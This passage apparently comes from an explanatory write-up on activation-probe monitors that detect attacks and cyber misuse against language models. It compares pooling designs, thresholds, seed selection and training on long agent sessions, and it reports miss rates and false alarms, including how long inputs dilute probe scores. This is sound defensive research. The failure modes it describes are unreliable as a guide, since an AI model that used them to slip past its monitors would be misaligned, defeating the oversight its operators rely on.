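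False alarms for the attention-trained MultiMax probe fell from 44% to 3.8%, while it still caught nearly all long attacks. Much of its original problem therefore came from the threshold, although the new weights may also have led the researchers to select a different training run. However, the probe missed 24.1% of short attacks, up from 8.4%. A separate threshold for long inputs might avoid that trade-off.

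Ordinary attention had no false alarms on long inputs, so a lower threshold for them might help it too. The researchers did not test length-dependent thresholds, and without an AUROC for the long inputs it is hard to tell how well the scores still rank them after dilution.

### Choosing among 100 training runs

A nonlinear probe's performance can depend on its random starting values. The researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds, kept the run with the lowest weighted error on the validation data and reported that run's test error. Across designs, this lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median run, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered more. Among median runs, the best design had an error of about 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the linear mean probe.

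The validation data contained no long inputs, so this selection could not identify the runs that worked best on them. For ordinary attention, the selected run had an error of 3.5%, but the best of the 100 runs on the test data had an error of 1.8%, lower than the selected run of any other design. The 1.8% figure is too optimistic because that run was picked using the test data, but it suggests that some attention probes trained on short prompts also worked well on long ones, and that a few long validation examples might have been enough to find them.

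The researchers resampled the seeds and repeated the selection to check whether rolling attention was better only by luck. Rolling attention beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of the resamples. It did no better than a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. That design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the text, and its test error was 2.53%. Scoring the rolling attention probe with MultiMax gave a slightly lower error of 2.50%, but the results varied much more between seeds, so the researchers preferred the rolling version.

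These resamples don't include uncertainty about the test examples. The miss rates in the table are based on 231 long attacks, so rolling attention missed about seven of them. Even a probe that missed none could have a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%.

### Training on long inputs

An alternative is to include long inputs in the training data. With ordinary attention pooling, this reduced the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, while the false alarm rate on long inputs rose from 0% to 1.2%. Ordinary attention trained this way had a weighted test error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the 2.64% for rolling attention trained on short prompts. Ordinary attention can therefore handle inputs of a million tokens, and its earlier failure came from training on short texts.

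The improvement over rolling attention was small, and training took 22 times the resources needed for short prompts. A million-token input produces a million activations, and the researchers had to keep moving data in and out of their processors' memory because the full set did not fit. This would be much less of a problem for texts of a few thousand tokens, such as most chat conversations.

The special designs seem unnecessary when the training and test data match. The researchers also trained probes for Gemma-2-9B on public datasets about truthfulness, ethics and news topics, and tested them on the same datasets. Ordinary attention and the AlphaEvolve designs had the highest median AUROCs, about 0.98. Rolling attention and MultiMax were within 0.01 of them, and a logistic regression baseline from earlier work reached about 0.95. The researchers conclude that ordinary attention may be best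 when a probe's inputs will not differ greatly from its training data.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust the linear results. The researchers' own linear probe reached only 0.81 on these datasets, far below logistic regression, and they attribute this to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The linear mean probe for Gemini may have had the same problem. Better training would not remove the dilution at 900,000 tokens, but it might have narrowed the gap on short inputs.

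### Probes trained on long agent sessions

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) later trained every probe on long texts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, they compared six probe designs on sessions in which an AI agent uses tools to work through a task. The sessions had a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. The researchers split them into passages and had a language model label each one as harmful or harmless, which gave them over a million training examples.

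Three of the designs are most relevant to pooling. One applies max pooling to token scores from a small neural network. Another applies attention pooling to everything written so far. The third is recurrent. It updates a summary of the session at every token, so it can learn what to keep and what to forget. The table gives AUROCs restricted to false-positive rates of at most 10% and rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. The last column covers separate, harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens.

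| Probe | Finding harmful passages | Flagging whole sessions | False alarms, coding sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.56% |
| Separate tokens, maximum | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.65% |
| Attention over everything so far | 0.786 | 0.930 | 1.62% |

All three did well at flagging whole sessions, but attention was the worst of the six designs at finding the harmful passages, probably because attention pooling keeps earlier text in its weighted average. If the user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, the request can keep the score high during the harmless refusal.

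The maximum produced false alarms in only 0.65% of the coding sessions, even though some were as long as the Gemini inputs. Alfano and colleagues trained the probes with a loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each passage, which lowers the scores of the harmless tokens most likely to trigger an alarm. They also set the thresholds using whole sessions. The two studies used different models and data, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a maximum can work on very long texts when both training and calibration include long texts.

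The labels mattered even more than the design. In a matched comparison, a recurrent probe scored 0.641 at finding harmful requests when trained with one label per session, and 0.900 when trained with one label per passage. The probe trained with session labels was slightly better at flagging whole sessions (0.958 against 0.947).

Alfano and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction, from long sessions to single short requests about cyberattacks. Here the pooling rule made almost no difference, with ordinary AUROCs of 0.962 for the recurrent probe, 0.956 for attention and 0.955 for the maximum.
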